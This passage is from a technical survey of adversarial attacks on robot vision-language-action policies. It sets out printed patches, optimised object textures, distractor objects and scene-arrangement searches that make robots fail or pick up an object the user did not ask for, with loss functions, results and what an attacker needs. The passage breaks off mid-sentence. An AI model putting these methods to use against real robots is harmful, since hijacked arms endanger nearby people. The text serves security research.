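A robot can fail to pick up a carrot in many ways, and an attacker who only wants failure can accept any of them. To make the robot pick up a knife instead, the attacker needs the gripper to reach the knife, close at the right moment and lift. If the gripper has to head within 15 degrees of an object to reach it, a patch that sends it in a random direction would miss the carrot 92% of the time but reach the knife only 8% of the time.

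An attacker who wants a particular robot action also has no fixed image to imitate. Brown and colleagues' sticker could make a classifier report a toaster partly because toasters have a recognisable look. *Hidden in Plain Sight* points out that robot actions have no such look, because which images lead to "move left" depends on the scene, the instruction and the position of the arm.

Huang and colleagues found that stopping the robot took a smaller patch than redirecting it when they attacked MolmoAct, a VLA model that sketches the gripper's path before the robot moves. With a patch covering about 1.9% of the image, the robot mostly did the user's task. At 2.6% it stood nearly still, and only larger patches moved it towards the attacker's task.

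Some attacks let the attacker choose part of the outcome without controlling how the robot moves. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, the attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle by putting the same patch under it.

### A fixed action

*Hidden in Plain Sight* makes patches that look like ordinary pictures and push the policy towards one fixed action. Its method, DURA, edits a picture with a diffusion model trained on images. DURA converts an ordinary picture into the model's internal representation, partly covers it with noise, and then removes the noise over 200 steps. After each step, it shifts the representation so that the victim's output moves closer to the chosen action:

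$$z_{t-1} = u_{t-1} - s\,g_t$$

$u_{t-1}$ is the result of the denoising step, $g_t$ is the gradient of the attack loss, and $s$ is the step size. Before each denoising step, DURA also mixes in 20% of the representation that the original picture would have had at that step without the attack, which keeps the result close to a natural image.

An attacker with the victim's weights computes $g_t$ directly. An attacker who sees only the actions that the policy returns can estimate it by trial and error. For each update, DURA makes $K = 2{,}048$ noisy variants of the patch, pastes them into the same camera images, and records how far the policy's action is from the chosen one:

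$$g_t \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k - b)\,c_t\,\epsilon_k$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the noise in variant $k$, $L_k$ is its loss, $b$ is a reference loss, and $c_t$ is a constant for that step. Suppose the representation is a single number, $c_t$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. If adding 1 to the number gives a loss of 3 and subtracting 1 gives a loss of 1, the estimate is $(1 \cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot(-1))/2 = 1$. The update then lowers the number, as subtracting 1 reduced the loss. The attacker doesn't need the policy's weights, but one patch takes 100 updates, or 204,800 variants, so the attacker must query the policy a great many times.

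The tests used OpenVLA and π0-FAST on LIBERO. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of all rollouts that fail, including those that would fail without a patch, so it does not measure whether the robot does what the attacker wants. Attack precision is the share of steps in each rollout that match the attacker's chosen action. The table gives both scores for OpenVLA, averaged over the four suites. The failure rates are for patches optimised on simulated images.

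| Patch | Failed rollouts | Steps matching the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary picture, not optimised | 39.5% | Not reported |
| DURA, using the weights | 100% | 82.0% |
| DURA, using only returned actions | 86.0% | 67.3% |

With access to the policy's weights, DURA made every rollout fail, but in the suite where it steered the robot least well, only 61% of steps matched the attacker's chosen action. An attack can therefore make the robot fail every time while controlling its actions fairly loosely.

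The precision score appears to measure how often the arm stood still. Freezing is weak evidence that the attacker controls the robot, because a policy that is merely disrupted may also freeze, as MolmoAct nearly did with a medium-sized patch. Testing an ordinary picture in the same place would show how much of the 82% comes from disruption, but the precision results compare DURA only with rollouts that had no patch.

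*Hidden in Plain Sight* also tested a printed patch on a Franka arm with one fixed camera, while the arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when it was gone, and stopped again when it returned. The paper also reports that the arm wrongly moved forward under attack. The stopping and resuming is good evidence that the patch caused the change, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials or any test with an ordinary printed sheet.

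### Another task the policy already knows

An attacker can redirect a robot to another task by using skills the policy already has. Huang and colleagues' attack, TRAP, does this with VLA models that produce a short plan before acting. GraspVLA's plan includes a box around the object it will grasp, MolmoAct's includes a line for the gripper's path, and InstructVLA's is a written subtask.

Huang and colleagues first tested how much the plan matters by giving each model an instruction for one task and a plan from another. GraspVLA did the task in the plan in 94.2% of rollouts and never did the task in the instruction. The other two models showed no clear preference for either.

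They then ran each model without a patch on the attacker's task and recorded its plan $r^*$ and actions. The patch has to make the model reproduce both while it receives the user's instruction $I$. The part of the loss that acts on the plan is

$$L_{\text{plan}} = -\sum_{t}\log P\big(r^*_t \mid r^*_{<t},\,\tilde O,\,I\big)$$

where $\tilde O$ is the image with the patch and $r^*_{<t}$ is the part of the plan before token $t$. A second part penalises the distance from the recorded actions.

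The attacker had white-box access to all three models, and a rollout counted as a success only if the robot completed the attacker's task. The table gives the success rates in simulation.

| Patch | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Optimised on actions only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised on the plan only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% |
| Optimised on both (TRAP) | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% |

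Changing the plan was nearly enough to steer GraspVLA and MolmoAct, but not InstructVLA. When the patch was optimised on the plan alone, InstructVLA wrote the attacker's subtask but then repeated the same few actions without completing it. Adding the action loss raised the attack's success rate on InstructVLA from 4.0% to 33.7%. TRAP's average success rate fell only from 52.5% to 51.6% on object layouts that the attacker had not used.

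The robot also responds to the user's instruction, so rewording the instruction can make a patch less effective. Huang and colleagues rephrased commands such as "pick orange" while keeping the patch the same. The attack's success rate barely changed on MolmoAct, from 72.0% to 70.6%, but fell from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA.

They also tried to make one patch that would cause the same behaviour under several different instructions. When the instructions named objects in the scene, the attack succeeded in 0.7% of rollouts on MolmoAct, 6% on GraspVLA and 25% on InstructVLA. When the instructions were unrelated to the scene, such as picking up a box that was not there, the rates were 35.7%, 21% and 65%. A patch is therefore much better at redirecting a robot when the attacker knows roughly what the user will say, or when the instruction has little to do with the scene.

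In the test of printed attacks on GraspVLA, the robot picked up the knife instead of the carrot in about a third of the trials, both with an uncovered 20 cm patch and with 57 × 43 cm tablecloths that had objects standing on them.

The uncovered patch failed mainly because large arm movements produced images unlike those used to optimise it, and because GraspVLA sometimes drew its box around the patch instead of the knife. Huang and colleagues suggest that this second failure happened because the pattern had picked up some of the knife's colour and texture. In those cases, the patch changed the plan, but to a target the attacker did not intend.

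The tablecloth result is surprising because, in simulation, covering just 10% of a patch at its centre cut the attack's success rate to 0% for GraspVLA, 2.8% for MolmoAct and 20% for InstructVLA. The cloth had about six times the area of the smaller print, so a few objects on it may have left enough of the pattern visible, but Huang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Later work builds on TRAP, including the closed-loop optimisation of Ye and colleagues. Their printed patch redirected a real arm in 8 of 15 trials. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can also redirect a policy by slightly rewording its instruction. Like TRAP, this attack relies on a skill the policy already has, and the results count only scenes in which the policy can complete the attacker's task when asked directly.

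### An arbitrary path

If the attacker's goal lies outside the policy's training, the policy may have no useful behaviour to copy. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* demonstrated this on PushT. The obvious attack moves the T-shaped block's target in the scene, records what the policy does, and optimises a patch to produce those actions with the target back in its usual place. With $o$ for the normal observation and $o^{\text{shift}}$ for the one with the moved target, the attacker minimises

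$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\,\big\lVert \pi(o\text{ with patch }\delta) - \pi(o^{\text{shift}})\big\rVert^2$$

This attack failed in all 40 trials. The policy also failed all 40 times when it ran without a patch and the target was moved in four directions, and its actions were nearly the same for all four positions. Every demonstration had used one fixed target, so the policy had learned to push the block there. Copying its actions therefore gave the attacker nearly the same actions to aim for with four different goals. Ye and colleagues can copy a policy's own behaviour because they choose a task that it has learned.

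The replacement, TAKO, doesn't ask the policy what to do. It optimises one patch for each direction, using a loss that rewards movement that way. For direction $c$, the attacker minimises

$$L_c(\delta) = -\sigma_c\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat a_{t,d_c}(o,\delta)\right]$$

Here $\hat a_{t,d_c}$ is the movement along axis $d_c$ at step $t$ of the chunk, $H$ is the chunk's length, and $\sigma_c$ is +1 or −1 depending on the direction. If a patch produces sideways movements of 1, 2, −1 and 2 cm, their average is +1 cm, so the loss is −1 for the "right" patch and +1 for the "left" patch. The −1 cm movement to the left matters little as long as the average is in the intended direction.

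Each patch took 500 optimisation steps and about ten minutes on a data-centre graphics card. During the task, a person watches the robot and holds down the key for a direction, and software pastes the matching patch into the camera image until they let go. The policy then returns to its normal behaviour.

The experiments covered PushT, a simulated delivery drone, a simulated agent moving through rooms and a real wheeled robot in a corridor. Directional success in the table is the share of 300 test images in which a patch shifted the predicted action in the intended direction, averaged over four directions. The last column counts the trials in which one of four researchers steered the robot to a target that the policy had not been trained to reach.

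| Task | Diffusion, full sampler | Diffusion, short sampler (DDIM) | Flow matching | Operator success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Simulated drone | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 40 of 40 |
| Simulated navigation | 65.8% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 40 of 40 |
| Real wheeled robot | 75.5% | 74.5% | 97.3% | 40 of 40 |

A patch with no effect would score about 50%, so the patches for simulated navigation were only modestly reliable. The operators still succeeded every time because they could see the robot's position and correct it. If 70% of equal-sized pushes go the right way and 30% go the opposite way, 50 pushes move the robot the right way by the equivalent of 20 pushes on average.

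The 100% success rate therefore comes from a person using four patches. The failed copying attack used a different loss and had no live operator, so the gap between 0 of 40 and 40 of 40 successes does not isolate the effect of the loss. An operator could hardly have steered the robot with the copying patches on PushT, though, because they all moved it along nearly the same path.

The patches also had ideal conditions. Each covered 25% of the image, at a fixed position, and the attacker needed the weights and live access to the camera stream. In PushT, the operator could steer the pusher with a patch covering 11% of the image, but had difficulty finishing the task. A patch covering 2.8% still shifted the action in the intended direction in 79% of images, but by too little for the operator to control the robot. A patch for moving right, covering 11% of the image, shifted the action by an average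 of 97 pixels when placed at the centre of the image, but only 6 when placed in the top-left corner.

PushT is the only manipulation task of the four, and in it a disc pushes a block around a flat simulated world, with no grasping. The real robot had no arm and drove along a corridor, and software pasted the patches into its camera image. The method also limits each pixel's change to a quarter of the brightness range, which suggests that it tints the image instead of covering part of it as a sheet of paper would.

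### What a printed, static pattern has achieved

The table compares the three attacks. "Access" means what the attacker needs to make the patch and, for TAKO, to use it.

| Attack | Policies attacked | Access | Success measure | Test on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DURA, fixed action | OpenVLA, π0-FAST | Weights, or only returned actions | Task failure; separately, steps matching the chosen action | Printed patch on an arm, no trial count |
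| TRAP, known task | MolmoAct, InstructVLA, GraspVLA | Weights | Robot completes the attacker's task | Printed patches on an arm, 41 successes in 115 trials |
| TAKO, arbitrary path | Diffusion and flow-matching policies for four tasks | Weights and live camera stream | Robot reaches the operator's target | Digital patches on a wheeled robot, 40 of 40 |

The evidence that printed, static patterns work is strongest for redirecting a robot to a known task. Huang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both made real arms pick up an object the user had not asked for, and counted only completed pick-ups as successes. Both teams calibrated the patch's colours beforehand and chose short tasks with the attacker's object already in view. Lee and colleagues also used printed objects to draw a real gripper towards the objects, although their robot only had to reach for a target.

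DURA's printed patch stopped a real arm on demand, demonstrating that a patch can trigger a fixed action. This is alarming for a robot working near people, but without trial counts, we can't tell how reliably the patch works.

No printed pattern in these experiments has driven a robot along an arbitrary path. TAKO depends on a person choosing new patches as the robot moves, and a printed pattern can't change. TRAP redirects a robot with one sheet, but the policy has already learned the movements for picking up the knife. For a path the policy has never learned, something else has to supply the sequence of movements, such as a screen in the robot's view that changes as it moves. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* leaves physical patches to future work.

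## Can the surface of the handled object carry the attack?

The object's surface can carry the attack, at least against the policies tried so far. Changing only the surface colours of the object the robot must pick up raised π0.5's failure rate in simulation from about 3% to about 70%.

If the attacker's pattern is on the handled object, the robot can't do the task without capturing it on camera, because a policy that turns its camera away from the object it has to grasp is already failing. In the viewpoint experiments, by contrast, the mustard bottle could leave the wrist camera's image while the arm went on to reach the soup can.

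### What the cameras see before and after the grasp

The view of an object depends on its pose relative to the camera. With $T_{\text{cam}}$ for the pose of the wrist camera in the room and $T_{\text{obj}}$ for the pose of the object, the relative pose is

$$T_{\text{rel}} = T_{\text{cam}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{obj}}$$

During the approach, the object stays still while the wrist camera moves, so $T_{\text{rel}}$ changes with every image. Once the fingers close, the object moves with the hand, so $T_{\text{obj}} = T_{\text{cam}}G$ for some constant $G$, and $T_{\text{rel}} = G$ until the robot lets go. The wrist camera then sees the same part of the surface at the same size in every image, as it would a sticker on the gripper. $G$ varies a little between rollouts because the robot doesn't always grip the object in the same place.

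The order is reversed for a fixed camera, which sees one side of the object during the approach and new sides as the hand lifts and turns it. A camera sees at most three faces of a box at once, so if an attacker colours only the side that faces the camera at the start, the pattern may turn out of view halfway through the task.

The fingers also hide part of the surface, and they hide a larger share of a small object. Two fingertips that each cover 2 × 4 cm hide 16 cm² of the object, which is 6% of the sides of a 6 × 6 × 12 cm carton but 25% of the sides of a 4 cm cube.

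### How Tex3D computes a texture

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues optimise textures for the objects in LIBERO's tasks, such as a black bowl, a milk carton or a tin of soup. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who attacked diffusion policies.) They use the two-renderer composite described in the section on moving cameras. MuJoCo, LIBERO's simulator, draws the background, and a differentiable renderer draws the object.

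Both renderers have to put the object in the same place and light it the same way. Chen and colleagues give both the same model-view-projection matrix, which converts each point of the object's mesh into a pixel position, and they also model the lighting. To check the match, they ran OpenVLA on unaltered objects drawn by the second renderer. OpenVLA failed only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points more often than with MuJoCo's images.

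Each vertex of the mesh, a corner of the small triangles that make up the surface, stores a colour. The colour at any other point is a weighted average of the colours at the three corners of its triangle. If a pixel shows a point with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the corners have brightnesses 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the pixel's brightness is 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.59. The gradient divides among the corners in the same proportions.

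Chen and colleagues credit per-vertex colouring with stabilising the optimisation. This is probably because each vertex influences many pixels in many views, whereas a cell of a fine texture image may be visible in only a few frames and receive a noisy gradient. Interpolating colours between vertices also rules out detail finer than the triangles, so the pattern should degrade less when the camera is far away. The method needs a dense mesh, since a plain cube with eight vertices would have only eight colours to optimise.

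For the targeted attack, they look for the vertex colours $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t} w_t\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \pi\big(O_{t,m}(c),\,l\big) - a_t^{\text{tgt}}\big\rVert_2$$

Here $O_{t,m}(c)$ is the image of the coloured object at time $t$ from view $m$, $l$ is the instruction, and $\pi$ is the policy. The attacker chooses the action $a_t^{\text{tgt}}$ to move the gripper towards a different target. Chen and colleagues also average over random changes of pose, distance, brightness, contrast and blur.

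The weight $w_t$ concentrates the optimisation on the frames that matter most to the motion. In one example trajectory, it is 0.20 at the start, 0.37 while the arm reaches, 0.90 at the grasp, 0.32 during the transfer and 0.20 when the robot puts the object down. Suppose a change of colour lowers the loss by 1 in the grasp frame and raises it by 0.3 in each of the other four. With every weight equal to 1, the total loss rises by 0.2, so the optimiser rejects the change. With the trajectory's weights, the total falls by 0.90 − 0.3 × 1.09, or about 0.57, so the optimiser accepts it.

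Chen and colleagues removed the components one at a time to measure how much each contributes. The table shows OpenVLA's failure rate under the untargeted attack.

| Version of the attack | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.1% |
| Whole scene in the differentiable renderer | 84.6% |
| Ordinary texture image instead of vertex colours | 82.9% |
| Equal weight for every frame | 82.1% |
| Lighting not aligned | 76.8% |
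| Random weight for every frame | 73.7% |
| One frame only | 69.0% |
| Geometry not aligned | 65.8% |

Geometry matters most, presumably because an object drawn slightly out of place makes the optimiser colour the wrong parts of it. Separating the object from its background mainly saves time, cutting a step from about 25 seconds to about 7.

### What Tex3D measured

The simulated tests cover four policies and all four LIBERO suites, with 50 rollouts per task. The failure rates include rollouts the policy would have failed without the attack, so the first column gives the baseline. "Random texture" means Gaussian noise on the object's surface.

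| Policy | No attack | Random texture | Optimised, untargeted | Optimised, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

The highest failure rate, 96.7%, comes from the targeted attack on OpenVLA in the Spatial suite, where the policy failed 15.6% of rollouts without an attack and 24.6% with a random texture. Under the targeted attack, the policies' actions came close to those the attacker chose, with an average difference of 0.018 for OpenVLA and 0.037 for π0.5. However, the failure rate measures failure of the user's task, which doesn't establish how often the gripper reached the attacker's alternative target.

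Chen and colleagues also compared the texture with a flat patch made with Wang and colleagues' method. In simulation, the patch made every rollout fail under its original conditions, but only 67.4% failed when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object was turned. The texture caused fewer failures than the patch under the original conditions, but its failure rate stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% when the camera angle, object rotation or object position changed.

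For the real-robot test, Chen and colleagues 3D-printed the objects for several pick-and-place tasks, along with adversarial copies. A Franka arm with a single colour camera attempted each task 100 times. The team shifted the position in these trials, and the table gives the range of failure rates.

| Printed attack | Failure rate on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Flat patch | 40.8–50.8% |
| Flat patch optimised over random transformations | 49.8–56.6% |
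| Textured object | 66.8–67.6% |

The texture did at least ten points better than either patch and hardly varied with position. For one task with 100 trials, a failure rate of 67% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 75%, so the lead over the stronger patch is less certain for any one task than for the average. The comparison includes only attacks, with no printed object with a random texture as a control. It also uses a single camera, so it cannot test whether one surface works in a wrist view and a fixed view together.

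### How much harm would any new texture do?

Unfamiliar appearance explains little of the damage in the Tex3D simulations, although a policy trained on one black bowl may fail on any bowl that looks different. Random noise raised the failure rate by 2 to 7 points on average, depending on the policy, while the optimised texture raised it by 64 to 71. Chen and colleagues also tried plain green, red, yellow and blue versions of the objects, which raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 2 to 9 points.

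Noise had a much larger effect on OpenVLA in a second experiment. In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) optimised one texture for a bowl and another for a plate, and each had to work in all ten tasks of a suite, whereas Chen and colleagues optimised a separate texture for each task. They used the same calibrated renderer for the original, noise and optimised textures. The table gives success rates over 100 rollouts, and its last two columns split the drop in success into the part that noise alone caused and the part that optimisation added.

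| Policy, suite, object | Original | Noise | Optimised | Lost to noise | Lost to optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial, plate | 80% | 80% | 53% | 0 | 27 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial, bowl | 77% | 53% | 25% | 24 | 28 |
| OpenVLA, Goal, plate | 77% | 67% | 58% | 10 | 9 |
| OpenVLA, Goal, bowl | 78% | 62% | 29% | 16 | 33 |
| π0.5, Spatial, plate | 100% | 97% | 33% | 3 | 64 |
| π0.5, Spatial, bowl | 99% | 98% | 40% | 1 | 58 |
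| π0.5, Goal, plate | 96% | 97% | 77% | −1 | 20 |
| π0.5, Goal, bowl | 95% | 95% | 72% | 0 | 23 |

For π0.5, the optimisation caused nearly all the damage. For OpenVLA, noise accounts for about a third of the damage, and for nearly half when the bowl carried the pattern in the Spatial suite.

The two teams' results for OpenVLA may differ because they used different controls. Dai and colleagues replaced the whole surface with noise, which removes the bowl's colour, whereas Chen and colleagues describe their control as a perturbation of the existing texture. However, the plain recolouring in *Tex3D* suggests that losing the right colour is not enough by itself to cause a 24-point drop. Dai and colleagues also drew only one noise pattern, and another might have done more or less harm.

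Earlier manipulation models were sensitive to colour too. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, 2024) tested five of them in 20 simulated tasks under 14 kinds of change, none optimised to make the models fail. A change in the target object's colour was among the three that lowered success most.

The effect of a pattern also depends on the attacked policy when the pattern lies under the object instead of on it. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, a random patch lowered the success rate of FastWAM, the policy used to optimise the attack, from 96% to 62%, and an optimised patch lowered it to 35%. For another policy, LaWAM, the rate fell from 99% to 92% with a random patch and to 42% with an optimised one. Compared with a plain tablecloth, the random patterns tested by Liu and colleagues lowered π0's success rate by about 20 points and π0.5's by about 6. The plain cloth alone lowered π0's rate from 79% to 43%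 on the Long suite. Random-texture results for one policy therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even one from the same family.

### Which way the texture pushes the arm

A random texture shouldn't push the arm in a direction the attacker chose, so steering is further evidence that the optimisation matters. Dai and colleagues optimised the texture to move the gripper upward. For π0.5, they computed the loss at a randomly chosen flow-matching step, using only the output that controls vertical movement.

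To measure the effect, they computed the policy's action twice at each state of the attacked rollout, once from the image with the textured object and once from a clean image, using the same starting noise. On the Spatial suite, the plate's texture raised the vertical command by 0.11 on average and the bowl's texture by 0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1. The noise texture raised it by less than 0.02. In one failed rollout, the arm alternated between downward corrections and upward pushes until it ran out of time.

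The harm depends on the direction in which the attack pushes the arm. With the plate's texture, π0.5's success rate fell to 33% for an upward target, to between 38% and 68% for horizontal targets, and only to 91% for a downward target. Dai and colleagues explain that the arm has to move down to reach the object anyway, so a downward push often agrees with the task.

OpenVLA often failed without making the motion the attack was meant to cause. The bowl's texture cut its success rate to 25% on the Spatial suite, the largest loss for that policy, but the gripper's vertical command moved slightly down instead of up. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the policy's weak tolerance of changed appearance. Their explanation fits the noise results, and it means that a high failure rate on OpenVLA is poor evidence that an attack controls the policy.

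These results come from simulation, where the same calibrated renderer supplied the gradients and rendered the object during the tests. The textures were therefore never tested with a different renderer or in printed form.

### What an attacker would have to make

An attacker needs more information to alter an object's surface than to print a patch on a sheet of paper. Both teams used the victim policy's weights, a 3D model of the object, camera positions and recordings of the task. Someone then has to wrap the real object or swap it for the altered one without being noticed.

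*Tex3D* produces a colour for each vertex, but full-colour printing usually starts from a flat image that software wraps around the shape, so the colours usually need converting before the object can be printed. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2024) describes such a conversion for another kind of adversarial object. Its workflow unwraps the mesh into flat coordinates, saves the colours as texture maps, prints the object and photographs it to test it. A printed copy may also be lighter or more slippery than the product it replaces. Chen and colleagues avoided this difference by printing the ordinary objects as well, but a real attacker would have to match the weight and grip of the original tin or carton.

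A person must still recognise the altered object for what it is. Chen and colleagues let each colour differ from the original by at most 6%, 13% or 25% of the brightness range, and in one version also penalised the overall difference. All the settings raised failure rates substantially, and larger limits raised them further. They call the weakest changes nearly imperceptible. A computed measure of visual similarity, which only approximates what a shop worker would notice, rated their objects closer to the originals than images with a flat patch.

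Small changes are also the most likely to be lost in printing, as the pixel limits on the *DRIFT* patch suggested. An attacker who wants the tin to look innocent and the attack to work reliably may have to test changes of several strengths in front of a real camera.

### A patch, a bystander or the object itself

An object that the task doesn't involve is easier to introduce, because it only has to be near the robot. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a sphere with a radius of 3 cm and optimised its texture without gradients. They randomly changed every cell of the texture up or down, ran the robot with that change and with its opposite, and moved the texture in the better direction. Each update takes two attacked rollouts, and each combination of policy and task takes about 1,000. The optimisation took about a week on a data-centre graphics card, while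 Lee and colleagues' bottle, made with gradients, took about five hours on a consumer card.

Yang and colleagues report that the sphere lowered average success by 31% to 40% for π0 and RDT, a diffusion-based VLA model, in 13 simulated two-arm tasks. They report a transfer rate of 81% to 82% when the attack was moved to a real two-arm robot. Success still fell considerably when only one camera could see the sphere.

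| Carrier | What the attacker places | What the attacker needs to know | Fixed camera | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch on the table | A printed sheet | Weights of the victim or of a similar policy | Strong if the print faces the camera | Shrinks at steep angles and may leave the view |
| Bystander object | An extra object near the robot | Weights, or the results of many rollouts | Visible unless something blocks it | Usable from any side, but may leave the view during the approach |
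| Handled object | A replacement for the object in the task | Weights, the object's 3D model and recordings | New sides appear when the hand turns | In view during the approach, then fixed in the image after the grasp |

The surface of the handled object is the best place for an attack through a wrist camera, but a texture made for it fits only one shape. *One Patch, Many Policies* argues for flat patches on these grounds, since one sheet works with any object. Dai and colleagues' textures work across ten tasks, but only on the bowl or plate they were made for. This limit may partly explain their weaker effect on π0.5 in the Goal suite, where some tasks have the robot pick up something else, such as a packet of cream cheese.

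## Can ordinary objects, badly placed, make a policy fail?

Ordinary objects can make a policy fail, even when nobody intends it. In simulation, scattering up to twelve household objects around the target cut the success rates of two strong VLA models from over 70% to under 50%. Attackers who search for a bad arrangement can do more harm than random placement, and they need no printer, colour calibration or access to the policy's weights. But few experiments have searched over the positions of solid, unaltered objects.

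### Clutter that nobody optimised

Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, measured how random clutter affects manipulation policies. In six SIMPLER tasks, such as picking up a can of Coke or stacking cubes, they scattered 1 to 12 distractors from a set of 61 household objects over the workspace. To keep the 6,000 scenes fair, they placed the distractors clear of the target, left at least half of it visible to the robot's camera, and avoided distractors that would make the instruction ambiguous.

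The number of objects is a crude measure of clutter, because twelve grey blocks in a row look less cluttered than four bright packets in a heap. Rasouli and colleagues therefore used feature congestion, a measure from research on human vision that increases with the local variety of colours, contrasts and edge directions. They computed it for the robot's view and for a view from above, which also shows objects hidden from the robot behind others.

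The table gives the results in per cent. Rasouli and colleagues tested Octo and OpenVLA only on tasks that matched the models' training data, so those two rows can't be compared with the rest.

| Policy | Success, original scene | Success, with clutter | Success without touching a distractor | Rollouts that touched a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3 | 48.0 | 10.2 | 87.2 |
| π0 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 9.3 | 84.0 |
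| SpatialVLA | 58.7 | 24.0 | 8.4 | 68.4 |
| OpenVLA | 53.3 | 26.2 | 7.0 | 59.0 |
| Octo | 17.3 | 11.7 | 1.1 | 86.7 |

Success generally fell as feature congestion, a measure of visual clutter, rose, but adding more than five distractors made little further difference. CogACT and π0 had almost the same average success rate, yet π0 succeeded in only about 45% of the cases where CogACT did. An arrangement that makes one policy fail may therefore not make another fail.

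Rasouli and colleagues repeated the test on a real UR5e arm with a π0 model they had retrained on uncluttered demonstrations. Across 216 scenes with 0 to 16 distractors, success again fell as clutter grew, and a single extra object sometimes made the arm reach for the wrong thing.

Clutter lowers success rates by different amounts in different benchmarks. In the LIBERO tests by Guo and colleagues, adding three irrelevant objects lowered π0's success rate by only about three points. Policies tested on LIBERO learn from demonstrations of the same tasks in nearly the same scenes, which may explain part of the difference.

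*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) packed graspable objects more tightly around the target in 1,000 simulated indoor scenes and told the robot to pick up the target. The policies had no training in these scenes, and their success rates ranged from 2.8% for π0 to 18.0% for DreamZero, a world action model. With five or more distractors near the target, the success rate was less than half the rate with none.

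To find out how the policies failed, Guru and colleagues labelled 611 rollouts of three policies by hand:

| Outcome | Rollouts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper touched no object | 177 | 29% |
| It touched the target but did not grasp it | 159 | 26% |
| It went for the wrong object | 157 | 26% |
| It picked up the target | 92 | 15% |
| It hit a distractor on the way to the target | 26 | 4% |

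Going for the wrong object was the failure that became more common with clutter, and it accounted for almost the whole drop in success, though it was not the most common failure overall. This category includes any contact with a wrong object, even a brush with the fingers, so it may overstate how often the policy chose that object.

The three policies also tended to succeed in the same scenes. If their successes had been independent, all three would have picked up the target in about 5 of the 1,000 scenes, but they did so in 38. Guru and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from shared training data. In a sample of 396 recordings from DROID, which all three policies were trained on, only about one in six had four or more objects near the target.

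### Parameters, limits and a score

Random clutter is a baseline for judging a deliberately bad arrangement, just as a random noise patch is a baseline for judging an optimised patch. Finding the worst arrangement requires describing the scene in numbers, limiting those numbers so that the task stays possible, and scoring each scene by running the robot in it.

It takes three numbers to specify a solid object's position and three to specify its rotation. For a sheet of paper lying flat on the table at a fixed angle, two numbers are enough. Five upright mugs on the table take fifteen, because each has two coordinates and a handle direction.

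Without limits, the search would find trivial answers, such as a saucepan placed over the can that the robot should pick up. Rasouli and colleagues limited how much of the target the distractors could hide. Guru and colleagues kept a scene only if a planning program that knew every object's position could complete the task. Their planner doesn't avoid collisions, so a scene could pass even if the task can't be done without knocking something over. A search can also correct a candidate that breaks a limit. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026), which distorts the simulated collision shapes of objects, shrinks every distortion to the permitted size before testing it.

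The obvious score is 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds, but it gives a search little guidance. If the first ten arrangements all leave the policy working, they all score 0, and nothing indicates which of them came closest to causing a failure. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, add a graded part. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who made the adversarial tablecloth.) For a rollout of $N$ steps, their score is

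$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(A^i_{\text{clean}},A^i_{\text{adv}}\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb I_{\text{fail}}$$

Here $A^i_{\text{clean}}$ is the action at step $i$ in the normal scene, $A^i_{\text{adv}}$ is the action in the altered scene, and $\mathbb I_{\text{fail}}$ is 1 if the task fails. Suppose a rollout has 100 steps and $\lambda$ is 1,000. An arrangement that leaves every action unchanged scores −100. One that lowers the average cosine between the actions to 0.6 scores −60 if the robot still succeeds and 940 if it fails. $\lambda$ is large because the actions can change a lot without the task failing. Any $\lambda$ above $2N$ ranks every failure above every success.

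The graded part is only a rough guide because it compares actions with the same step number, even if the arm is in a different position by then. A policy that starts from random noise would also get a slightly different score each time it ran in the same scene.

### CMA-ES step by step

The attacker cannot usually compute a gradient of this score, because it depends on a whole simulated rollout with contacts between solid objects. Liu and colleagues use CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which needs only the scores. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over the scene's parameters, with a mean $m$, a step size $\sigma$ and a covariance matrix $C$ that describes its shape, and repeats these steps:

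1. Draw several candidate scenes, $x_i = m+\sigma y_i$ with $y_i\sim\mathcal N(0,C)$.
2. Run the policy in each one and compute its score.
3. Rank the candidates and keep the best few.
4. Move the mean to their weighted average, $m\leftarrow\sum_i w_i x_i$, with the largest weight on the best candidate.
5. Stretch the distribution in the directions where the best candidates lay.
6. Increase the step size if the mean keeps moving the same way, and reduce it if successive moves cancel out.

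Step 5, in simplified form, is

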